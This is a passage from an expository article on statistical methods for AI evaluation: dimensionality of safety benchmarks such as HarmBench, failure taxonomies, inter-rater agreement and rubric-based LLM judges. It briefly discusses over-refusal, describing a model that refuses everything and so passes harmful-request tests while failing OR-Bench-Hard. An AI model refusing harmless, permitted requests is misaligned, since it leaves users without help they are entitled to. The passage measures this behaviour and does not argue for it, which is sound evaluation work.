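The best fit with a single ability has a log-loss of 0.322. Splitting by the three response types lowers this to 0.258, which is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%. The three-type fit had the lower log-loss in all five splits, by between 0.060 and 0.067. Going on to seven harm domains lowers the log-loss by only another 0.003, which is less than the standard deviation of either fit's log-loss across the splits (0.006).

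AIC and BIC are both lower, and therefore better, for three response types than for seven domains. Each extra dimension in a confirmatory fit adds 81 parameters, one ability per AI model, so the four extra dimensions add 324. They reduce the −2 ln L term by 394, but the AIC penalty for those parameters is 648, so AIC rises by 254. With about 25,800 visible results, the BIC penalty is about 10.2 per parameter, so BIC rises by 2,897.

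Three dimensions do better than one on every measure within both the Rasch and 2PL families, but comparing BIC across the two families can mislead. The three-type Rasch model has the lowest BIC in the table, but the one-ability Rasch model also has a lower BIC than the three-type 2PL (21,066 versus 22,183). That difference arises because the Rasch model drops 398 separate discriminations, so it isn't evidence that one dimension is enough.

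The log-loss of 0.470 for the one-ability 2PL is suspiciously high. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL should match the visible results at least as well. It matched them much worse, which suggests that the fitting program did not find good parameter values. The exploratory fit with three dimensions has a similar problem, since it could in principle reproduce the three response types but performed worse than them even on the visible results. Stewart and colleagues sensibly measure the gain from the strongest single-ability model, which has a log-loss of 0.322, rather than from the 2PL.

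The exploratory fits are still evidence against a single ability. Their log-loss stayed between 0.282 and 0.287 with two to ten dimensions, so no number of dimensions was clearly best. The researchers also compared the correlations between items with those in random tables that had the same pass rates. Several patterns stood out from the random tables, whereas one ability plus noise should have produced only one.

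### Why copyright separates

In the three-type fit, the standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785. Copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. In the seven-domain fit, copyright correlates with the other six domains at 0.34 to 0.64, while those six mostly correlate with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85.

Stewart and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Whether a model prints a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorized them in training. A model that never learned the lyrics can pass without refusing anything, so its pass is no evidence of how it would respond to a request for malware.

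The separation might have come only from the copyright items, so the researchers removed them and compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model (standard and contextual) on the remaining items. The two-ability model did better in all five new splits, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This difference is much smaller than before, and a better-fitting one-ability model might narrow it further, because the baseline was the one-ability 2PL, the type of model that fitted so badly on the full set. The researchers don't think this check establishes two distinct attributes. There is a strong case for reporting copyright separately and a weaker one for also separating standard from contextual requests.

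Splitting HarmBench's score once, by response type, captures nearly all the predictive gain that the seven domains offer, so there is little statistical reason to split it further. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may still want a separate figure for chemical and biological harm because it bears on that decision.

Stewart and colleagues conclude that one dimension is too few for HarmBench, but they don't claim that it has three true dimensions. Three and seven dimensions predict about equally well, so the data don't show which number is correct. The result also applies only to the AI models and judges in the study. The hidden results were scattered across the table, so every AI model and every item also had visible results. The test therefore doesn't show how well the three abilities would describe a new model.

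### Differences between developers

If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues tested this on 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the two developers only within each band. Suppose 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models in one band pass an item. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 3. The test combines the three bands into one odds ratio for each item.

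Testing 398 items would produce many large ratios by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference, and flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the largest ratio in 95% of the simulations. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on a single ability, but only 1 flag remained when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

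A merged score can create such flags. If one developer's models are better than a rival's on copyright items but worse on contextual requests, they can pass copyright items more often than rival models with the same overall ability. Comparing models with the same copyright ability removes the discrepancy. This fits the idea that HarmBench mixes several attributes.

The fall from 13 to 1 doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The researchers estimate copyright ability from the same items they test, so the estimate can hide a real difference between developers. A looser test, which sets a cutoff for each item separately, flagged 94 items before the split and 50 after it, when about 20 would be expected by chance. The finer seven-way matching still left two flags, both in cybercrime.

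### More safety tests, and criteria that disagree

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated one ability for each of 134 AI models on each of eight safety benchmarks, then looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

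The first of these is associated with higher scores on some tests and lower scores on others. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlation between OR-Bench-Hard and two of the tests of harmful requests was about −0.7. A model that refuses everything would pass one kind of test and fail the other, and averaging the two scores would partly hide this.

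The usual criteria for choosing the number of factors gave different answers. In a fit to the individual items, BIC was lowest at two dimensions. Predictions for held-out AI models were still improving at four, with the log-likelihood rising by 14,718 for the second dimension, 6,794 for the third and 2,286 for the fourth. A standard index of fit for the eight abilities first reached its conventional threshold at three. A comparison with shuffled data gave an upper limit of 22, which the researchers consider far too high because they had so many more items than models. They use three factors but are confident only that there are at least two.

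An analyst who tried all these criteria and reported only one could defend almost any number of dimensions from two upwards. It is better to choose the criterion beforehand or to report how that number changes with the criterion.

### Two dimensions in sixteen benchmarks

In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, which analyzes reasoning and safety together in a similar way. It is a multidimensional IRT model fitted to the results of 100 openly available AI models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite, but the IRT model was fitted without this grouping. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and both appeared again each time the researchers repeated it.

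BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, so evaluators usually count it as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and −0.06 with the safety dimension. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any prejudice about age can matter. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model is bad at following the story. An evaluator who averages BBQ into a safety score gives models credit for safety when they are good at reasoning.

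Ai2's safety dimension almost certainly runs backwards, with high values for less safe models. HarmBench and WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get round safety training, both correlate with it at −0.90, yet Ai2 judges both to be aligned with their stated goal. The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary. If an analyst reverses the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination on one dimension, a(θ − b) stays the same and so does every prediction. If so, −0.90 is a strong link to safety, and the −0.41 for MATH means that models better at mathematics also tended to be somewhat safer. BBQ's correlation of −0.06 is negligible either way.

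BenchMIRT also supports separating the copyright questions from the rest of HarmBench. The standard and contextual questions followed the safety dimension closely, while the copyright questions followed it much less. This confirmation is useful because it comes from a different set of results, although some AI models may be in both studies.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the pass-or-fail results that the researchers had hidden. A simpler method, which assumed that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, correctly predicted 70%. The simpler method ignores that some questions are harder than others. An IRT model with a single ability would also account for this, so the gain isn't evidence for two dimensions in particular. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly hidden questions.

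### One general capability or 35 abilities

Studies of capability seem to disagree widely about the number of dimensions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the results behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between AI models as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so it measures how well a model does across the benchmarks in general.

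The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

By contrast, *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics alone with 35 abilities, estimated for 41 AI models. A language model listed the knowledge and skills that each item required, experts revised the list, and the researchers chose the level of detail, so the abilities were not derived from the patterns of passes and failures. The language model then marked which abilities each item needed, and experts checked a tenth of those labels. The same procedure gave 27 abilities for physics, 58 for chemistry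 and 12 for computer science. AI models presumably don't have twice as many abilities in chemistry as in physics, so these counts mainly reflect how finely people chose to divide each subject.

The two findings can both be true because abilities can be distinct and still rise together. Suppose a set of AI models has 35 different abilities, every pair of which correlates at 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for

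(1 + 34 × 0.5) / 35 = 51%

of the variation, about as much as Epoch AI found. The other 49% is spread evenly over 34 components with about 1.4% each, none of which stands out. An analyst would see one large component and what looks like noise, although half of the variation comes from differences between abilities. A component stands out only if several tests share it, so a skill measured by one benchmark looks the same as random error.

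Epoch AI describes two explanations for its large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are largely unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

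The answer affects whether to split a capability score. If the link between capabilities is deep, a single score predicts most of what a user needs to know. If the link is contingent, a single score works only while developers keep improving everything together, and a model whose developer neglected one area could do much worse there than its total suggests.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that their 35 abilities are useful is weaker than it looks. They estimated abilities on 90% of the items in a benchmark and predicted results on the rest. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an item the tested model passed got a higher prediction than an item it failed. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89, while a standard one-ability IRT model got 0.50, which is no better than chance.

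The one-ability model could not have scored differently, because the researchers gave every new item the same default difficulty. It therefore predicted that a given AI model had the same chance of passing every new item, and identical predictions always produce the same AUC. The 35-ability version could use an item's labels. If nearly every AI model fails items labelled "multi-step problem solving", the fit may give them all a low ability there and correctly predict more failures. That would show that the label marks hard items, but not that AI models differ in that skill. A fairer baseline would have a single ability and estimate each new item's difficulty from its labels.

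The researchers also compared ability estimates across three benchmarks. For 14 of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in each benchmark, the estimates had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. But general mathematical strength would also produce these correlations. To show that algebra is a separate ability, the researchers would need algebra estimates on one benchmark to correlate more strongly with algebra estimates on another than with geometry estimates. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items were unreliable even within one benchmark, so many of the finest categories have too few items to test this way.

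### Too few AI models, and too closely related

Human exams can have thousands of test-takers, while the studies above have between 41 and 134 AI models and often far more items than models. With so few models, an item often divides them perfectly by chance, so that all the stronger ones pass and all the weaker ones fail. A steeper curve always fits such an item better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

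Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their item estimates by dividing their AI models into two halves and fitting each separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. This rose to 68% when the researchers assumed in the fitting that extreme values are unlikely. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that classical fitting methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

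The 81 models in the HarmBench audit are also related. They include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4 both with and without extended reasoning, so they provide less evidence than 81 unrelated models would. A quirk that one developer's models share from their training can also look like a general dimension of ability, as Claudiness shows.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that IRT's parameters also depend on which models are tested. If an analyst adds many very weak models to a set of strong ones, the correlations between items rise because the weak models fail nearly everything, and a single general dimension appears more dominant. The choice of benchmarks matters just as much, since a skill that no benchmark tests can't appear as a dimension. Ai2 found reasoning and safety dimensions using reasoning and safety benchmarks,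 and it acknowledges that a different mix could produce other dimensions.

### Dimensions that resist naming

Even a stable dimension may not have an obvious meaning. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used exploratory factor analysis on 60 AI models and 44 tasks. They kept eight factors and named them with help from language models. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, redundant ones appeared. The researchers present eight as a reasonable balance for these tasks, not as the one correct number.

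Some of the eight factors are easy to interpret. The one they call long-document comprehension depends on eight tasks that involve reading or summarizing text, all with loadings of 0.79 or more. (A loading is the correlation between a task and a factor, when the factors are independent.) "Social and ethical judgment" is much more doubtful. Its highest positive loadings are 0.38 for CivilComments, which is about toxic comments, and 0.33 for MMLU, the broad knowledge test. A loading of 0.38 means the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in that task. A reader who saw only the name would think the researchers had measured something much more definite.

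The "contextual harm" factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found may also have the wrong name. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and a set of health questions called Health-ORSC. Of the eight benchmarks, the researchers graded only these two by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. Models that word their refusals in a standard way could score well on both, regardless of how well they avoid harm. The researchers caution that their factor names summarize patterns and are not necessarily validated. Regrading both benchmarks with a language model, and checking whether they still form a factor, would help show whether the factor reflects the models' behaviour or the grading.

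## Sorting failures by what went wrong

A table of passes and failures shows which items a model failed, but not whether it lacked knowledge, made an arithmetic error or misread the question. An evaluator has to read the failed answers to tell these apart, and can then sort them into failure categories and count how many fall into each.

Counts of failures by category are harder to trust than subscores. Sorting failures requires judging what caused each one, and people disagree about causes much more than about whether an answer is correct.

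### From failed answers to categories

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw a sample of failures. Take some from every model and type of task, because the weakest models produce the most failures and would otherwise dominate. If one kind of mistake makes up 2% of all failures, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.
2. Set aside defects of the test or the grader, such as a wrong reference answer, a garbled question, a transcript that breaks off early or a correct answer marked wrong. Count these separately.
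3. Write free notes. Describe each remaining failure in a sentence or two and quote the passage where it went wrong, without choosing from a list of categories.
4. Group the notes that describe the same mistake.
5. Define each category, with one example that belongs and one near miss that doesn't. For "misread the question", the example might be a model that works out a weekly cost when the question asks for a monthly one. The near miss would be a model that restates the question correctly and then forgets to convert weeks to months.
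6. Relabel a fresh sample. Two people apply the definitions to failures that played no part in building the categories, without seeing each other's labels.
7. Revise the definitions that caused disagreement, and test them on another fresh sample.

There is no complete list of ways to fail, so evaluators may keep finding new categories as they read more samples. They also need a rule for when to stop adding them.

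The quality of the notes is limited by the material the annotators read. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out research tasks. An agent's final report may claim a result that its code never produced, so the experts also read the logs, code and data files. Three of the experts then independently labelled 50 of the 800 runs.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model the question, the failed answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution requires and checks the failed answer against each requirement. It then picks the first major error, on the grounds that it probably caused any later ones, and gives it a short title.

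In the second stage, the language model groups the titles. It drafts categories from one batch, revises them with each new batch, and then reviews the list for overlap. It assigns each title to one category and can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is a fixed list of 17 failure categories, made by applying ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of those that 83 models had made on 35 datasets. The largest categories are "missing required element" (15.6% of failures), "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%). On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the failures had little to do with reasoning, so a developer who saw only the low score might train the wrong skill.

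The categories can also mislead. On one question, the model had to find the number of regions formed by nine planes. It used a formula that applies only to planes in general position, which these were not, and ErrorMap classified the failure as a "computation error". A developer seeing a high count there might give the model a calculator, which would not have helped with this question. The category "inappropriate refusal" covers unjustified refusals, yet one of its subcategories is for failures to refuse disallowed requests. Adding a near miss to the definition, meaning a similar case that doesn't belong in the category, could have prevented this.

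ErrorMap also has trouble with the second step of the procedure, setting aside faulty tests. One dataset contains the question "what does tasmar contain". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone and explained what the drug treats. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and lactose, so ErrorMap recorded the missing ingredient list as an error. Many people asking that question would be satisfied with GPT-4o's answer. ErrorMap's language model can report that it found no error, but it judges the answer against the reference, so it will often miss faults in the reference.

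Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the labels by showing another model each failure with its assigned category and a randomly chosen alternative. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. In a more revealing test, they reworded ErrorMap's instructions and ran it again. Of 100 new titles they compared with the originals, 25 named a different error, and most of the others differed only in scope or detail.

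The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. With reworded instructions and a larger sample, ErrorMap produced a list that matched the original with 88% precision and 88% recall. With a smaller model and half the original sample, recall fell to 52%, though the new list still covered eight of the ten most common categories. None of these tests measured whether two people would give the same failure the same label.

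### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and decide whether each one shows a misread question. Both say yes on 20 and both say no on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater saying yes alone on 10. They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each rater says yes 30% of the time, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 9% of transcripts (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 58%.

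Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

The correction matters most for rare labels. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two language models judged why teams of robots had failed. They agreed on the label "wrong reasoning" in 80% of cases, the same as the two raters above, but kappa was only 0.17, which implies an expected agreement of about 76%. Two people also labelled 12 of the runs, and neither marked a hallucination as the decisive fault. Observed and expected agreement are both 100% for that label, so kappa is undefined (0/0). Their perfect agreement is no evidence that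 they would recognise a decisive hallucination.

The raters' task matters as much as their agreement score. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected failure labels that someone else had already assigned. They agreed on 97.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.53, but two reviewers can both accept a label that neither would have chosen. In another part of the study, two of the researchers labelled 154 failed runs from scratch and chose identical sets of labels for 144, which is much better evidence that other people could use the categories.

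Raters often discuss their disagreements until they settle on one answer, which produces perfect agreement even when the definitions are poor. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore reports agreement from before the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 for which agent had caused a failure and 0.64 for the step where it began. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), the second annotator practised on separate cases, then labelled 150 failures mixed with 50 steps that were not failures, without seeing the earlier labels. Including the 50 steps also tests whether an annotator can recognise when nothing has gone wrong.

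MAST is a widely used set of categories for failures in systems where several AI agents work on a task together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study of seven such systems and more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between the agents, and poor checking of the result. One run can have several labels. Agreement between human annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88.

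A language model that labelled runs reached a kappa of 0.58 against the human labels, and 0.77 once its instructions included worked examples. On systems that weren't used to build the categories, it reached 0.79. So people and a well-instructed model can apply MAST consistently, but the list may still be incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to fit three of its own failure cases into MAST. Two matched existing categories, but no single category clearly covered the third, in which the agents sought consensus and anchored on a midpoint.

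### When the order of the checks decides the result

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often models make a mistake called Compositional Collapse, and ended up showing how easily such a measurement can go wrong. A model makes this mistake when it notices something it has to account for in a problem but later drops or misapplies it. For example, a model might note that a price rises halfway through the year and then use the old price throughout.

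Twelve models attempted school-level word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable results and 1,546 failures. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then inspected all the transcripts, checking each one separately for evidence of Collapse, of Reasoning Drift (a correct start followed by an error that spreads) and of broken formatting. Failures with no such evidence went into a residual category.

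The definitions overlap. A model that forgets the price rise in its fifth step has also gone wrong after a correct start. The inspector found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of failures, and nearly all of these combined Collapse with Drift. But the program gave each failure only one label, by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. When it checked Collapse first, Collapse was the most common category for all twelve models. When Beesetty had it check Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common for eleven of them. Four of the models show the effect:

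| Model | Failures | Largest category if Collapse comes first | Largest category if Drift comes first | Failures that fit more than one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 184 | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

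Across all six orders that can affect the result, Collapse's share of failures ran from 26.4% to 76.4%. Even comparisons between models can reverse. Haiku has a slightly higher share of Collapse than Sonnet when Collapse comes first. When Drift comes first, Sonnet's share is 51.6% and Haiku's can be at most 45.8%, because Drift takes the rest. (Sonnet was also the inspector, so it was grading its own answers, which may explain why so few of its failures fitted two categories.)

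Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse. That share doesn't depend on the order, but it still relies on the inspector's judgement.

### A bad category or a bad instrument

To test that judgement, native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the transcripts. They and the inspector almost always agreed on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but they agreed little more often than chance on whether a failure was a case of Collapse (kappa 0.093). Of the 142 failures they compared, both called 38 Collapse and both rejected that label for 34. The inspector alone called 56 Collapse, and the native speaker alone called 14 Collapse. They therefore agreed on 50.7%, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

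To test whether Collapse was too vague to measure, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 failures. On the 121 where the second reader gave a definite answer, the two humans agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither reached 0.1 with the inspector. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem was probably how the inspector applied it.

Beesetty then gave the same Claude model the human readers' instructions. On 106 failures, its kappa against the second human round rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between the humans. Unlike these instructions, the original ones counted details the model had invented as well as ones it had noticed, told the inspector to look for every kind of failure, included no example, and told it to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty can't say which of these differences mattered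 most.

Beesetty concludes that poor agreement can reflect a flaw in the instrument rather than in the concept. The evidence supports this, with some qualifications. Both groups of readers saw the same example, so they may have shared an unusually narrow idea of Collapse. The second group also marked 21 failures as unclear. If all of those counted as Collapse, the kappa between the humans would fall to 0.467, still far above their agreement with the inspector.

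Sometimes the categories themselves are at fault. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked people and language models to judge whether later research had answered, partly addressed or ignored a scientific question. These categories describe outcomes rather than failures, but agreement between labelers is still a way to test them. Two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, and the models' agreement with one of those people was similar (0.17 to 0.26). The leading models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.60, so checking only their agreement would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

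In both studies, the automated labels agreed poorly with people's labels. Evaluators should measure how well two people agree with each other before they judge an automated rater, because only that agreement shows whether to rewrite the instructions or the categories. It was 0.659 in one study, which suggests rewriting the instructions, and 0.17 in the other, which suggests rewriting the categories.

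### The missing spots

Beesetty's inspector also reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Much of the difference came from one round of tests with only two problems, so it is weaker evidence of a bias in the inspector than it first seemed.

In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. This brings the total to 801 spotted animals out of 900, so the reference answer to one of the problems is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so only 99 of the 900 animals have spots and the answer is 11%. The models answered 11% in the Bengali transcripts, and no model gave the reference answer to either problem in either language.

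The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese failures on these problems as Collapse, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to 4 and 8. On one Chinese transcript, a reader in the second group noted unprompted that the problem didn't mention spots. The models had correctly solved the problem they were given, and the inspector had recorded a translator's omission as a reasoning failure. Outside this round, the inspector reported Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the native speakers.

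Beesetty found the missing clause by tracing the disagreement to particular items and reading them. An automatic check would have missed it, because the puppy problems had every number intact. Beesetty had compared the numbers in the different translations, but this only exposed another Chinese problem, in which eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes had become all the apartments. When normally strong models all fail an item, especially with the same wrong answer, it makes sense to check the question and the reference answer before naming a new kind of failure.

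### One label or several

If failures often fit two categories, annotators should be able to use both. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes can interact. The evaluator reports the share of failures that have each label. These shares can add up to more than 100%, and the order in which annotators check the categories doesn't affect them. It also helps to report how many failures have more than one label.

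A single label is useful when each failure has to go to one team for repair. The evaluator should then choose the rule for assigning the label in advance, and repeat the count with a different rule to see how much the results change. Labeling each failure by its earliest mistake, as ErrorMap does, is hard to do consistently. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models looked for the mistake in 40 agent runs, ten of which had succeeded. Opus matched each of the other models exactly on 6 to 19 of the runs, depending on the model. Allowing a difference of three steps raised the range only to 8 to 23.

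Some overlaps between categories disappear when evaluators separate two axes they had mixed together. For example, a failure can be both a crash, which is a symptom, and a memory error, which is a cause. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) gave each of 705 user-reported problems one label for its symptom and another for its root cause, and agreement was above 0.92 on both. *ATBench* (2026) labels unsafe behaviour by AI agents separately for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. The separate labels showed that the way the agent failed was the hardest to judge, with three annotators matching the final labels only 67.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% for both source and harm.

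### Redefining or merging a disputed category

If people agree with each other but not with the automated rater, the evaluator should change the rater's instructions and leave the category alone. If people disagree with each other, it helps to check whether one boundary causes most of the disagreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Agreement on the category for repeated or stalled progress was only 0.374 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It also accounted for 86 of the 123 labels that the researchers added when they settled the final annotations. They kept the category and wrote an explicit rule for it.

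Evaluators should test a new rule on failures the raters haven't seen, because raters may remember what they decided about the old ones. If the raters still can't separate two categories, the evaluator should usually merge them in the published figures. Higher agreement alone doesn't justify a merge, since merging every category into one would produce perfect agreement and no information. The merged category still has to help someone make a decision. If a developer would fix misread questions and overlooked conditions with the same training data, merging them loses little.

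Two categories can describe different failures even if they often occur together. Some pairs in MAST have correlations as high as 0.63, but one failure can lead to another, as when one agent makes a mistake and a second fails to check it. Both categories are worth keeping if the failures need different repairs.

### Comparing rates between models

An unreliable label can hide large differences between models. If the first group of native speakers was right, Beesetty's inspector reported Collapse in 73% of the failures that were Collapse (38 of 52) and in 62% of those that were not (56 of 90). If these rates held for every model, a model with a true Collapse share of 60% would have a measured share of about 69% (0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 62%), and one with a true share of 20% would have a measured share of about 64%. The 40-point difference would shrink to about four points, which is easy to mistake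 for noise. Beesetty chose the sample partly by the inspector's labels, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere, but any label with so many false alarms would have this problem.

Poor agreement on individual failures doesn't always make the overall rate wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Outside the puppy problems, the inspector labelled 56.5% of failures as Collapse and the native speakers 48.2%, although kappa was only 0.180. But the mistakes may not cancel in the same way for another model. Before comparing two models, an evaluator should use a human-labelled sample from each to check whether the rater makes similar mistakes on both. The sample should include the hard cases, because the rates may look closer without them. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, mostly those in which the models did best, the inspector and the humans reported Collapse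 at nearly the same rate.

The models should also have answered the same items, with the defective ones removed, and the same rater should have labelled their failures under the same instructions. Even then, a share of failures can be misleading. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 items, and 40 of those failures are misread questions. If its developer fixes only 50 arithmetic mistakes, misreadings rise from 40% to 80% of failures but stay at 4% of all answers. Most comparisons between models should therefore report each type of failure as a share of all answers.

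## Breaking one judgement into many criteria

Evaluators must know which answers failed before they can sort the failures. An essay or a piece of legal advice is rarely just right or wrong, and a single mark out of ten doesn't show what was missing. A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. The grader is now often a language model, called a judge.

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several broad qualities such as clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

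The score of an atomic rubric is a weighted sum. For criterion k, let gₖ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and let wₖ be its weight. An answer's score on m criteria is then

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why there are leap years and which years they are. Answer A is: "The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so every fourth year gets an extra day. 1900 was a leap year." Answer B is: "Years divisible by four are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400." A grader who asks only whether each answer "is accurate and complete" has to say no to both. Separate criteria show how they differ:

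| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that an orbit takes about a quarter of a day more than 365 days | 3 | yes | no |
| Says that every fourth year is normally a leap year | 3 | yes | yes |
| Says that most century years are exceptions | 2 | no | yes |
| Says that century years divisible by 400 are leap years | 1 | no | yes |
| Makes no false statement | 3 | no | yes |
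| Score | 12 | 6 | 9 |

B lacks only the reason for leap years. A fails three criteria and loses six points, but all three failures come from one gap in knowledge, the rule about centuries. Adding criteria risks this kind of double counting.

### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the splitting with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A language model reads the question and eight sample answers, then drafts criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model has to split it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to help choose between them. For example, all eight answers might explain leap years, while only two mention the exception for centuries.

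The program then removes criteria it treats as misdirected because they favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over those from the stronger GPT-4o. It also uses a language model to remove criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The loop ends once the program has rejected 15 proposals.

These rules suit ranking answers better than checking whether an answer is acceptable. Even if all eight samples met the criterion "recommends no dangerous dose", a hospital would still want to check every future answer against it. The test for misdirected criteria could also remove a good criterion if it describes a fault more common in GPT-4o's answers than in the small model's.

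### Why overlapping criteria add little

Shen and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong answer from a pair. They treat each criterion as a vote. Its edge, μₖ, measures how far its votes lean towards the better answer on average. An edge of 1 means it always votes correctly, 0 means its votes carry no information, and a negative edge means it tends to favour the worse answer. The rest of its behaviour is noise. Under some assumptions about the noise,

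P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−½ Δ² / V),

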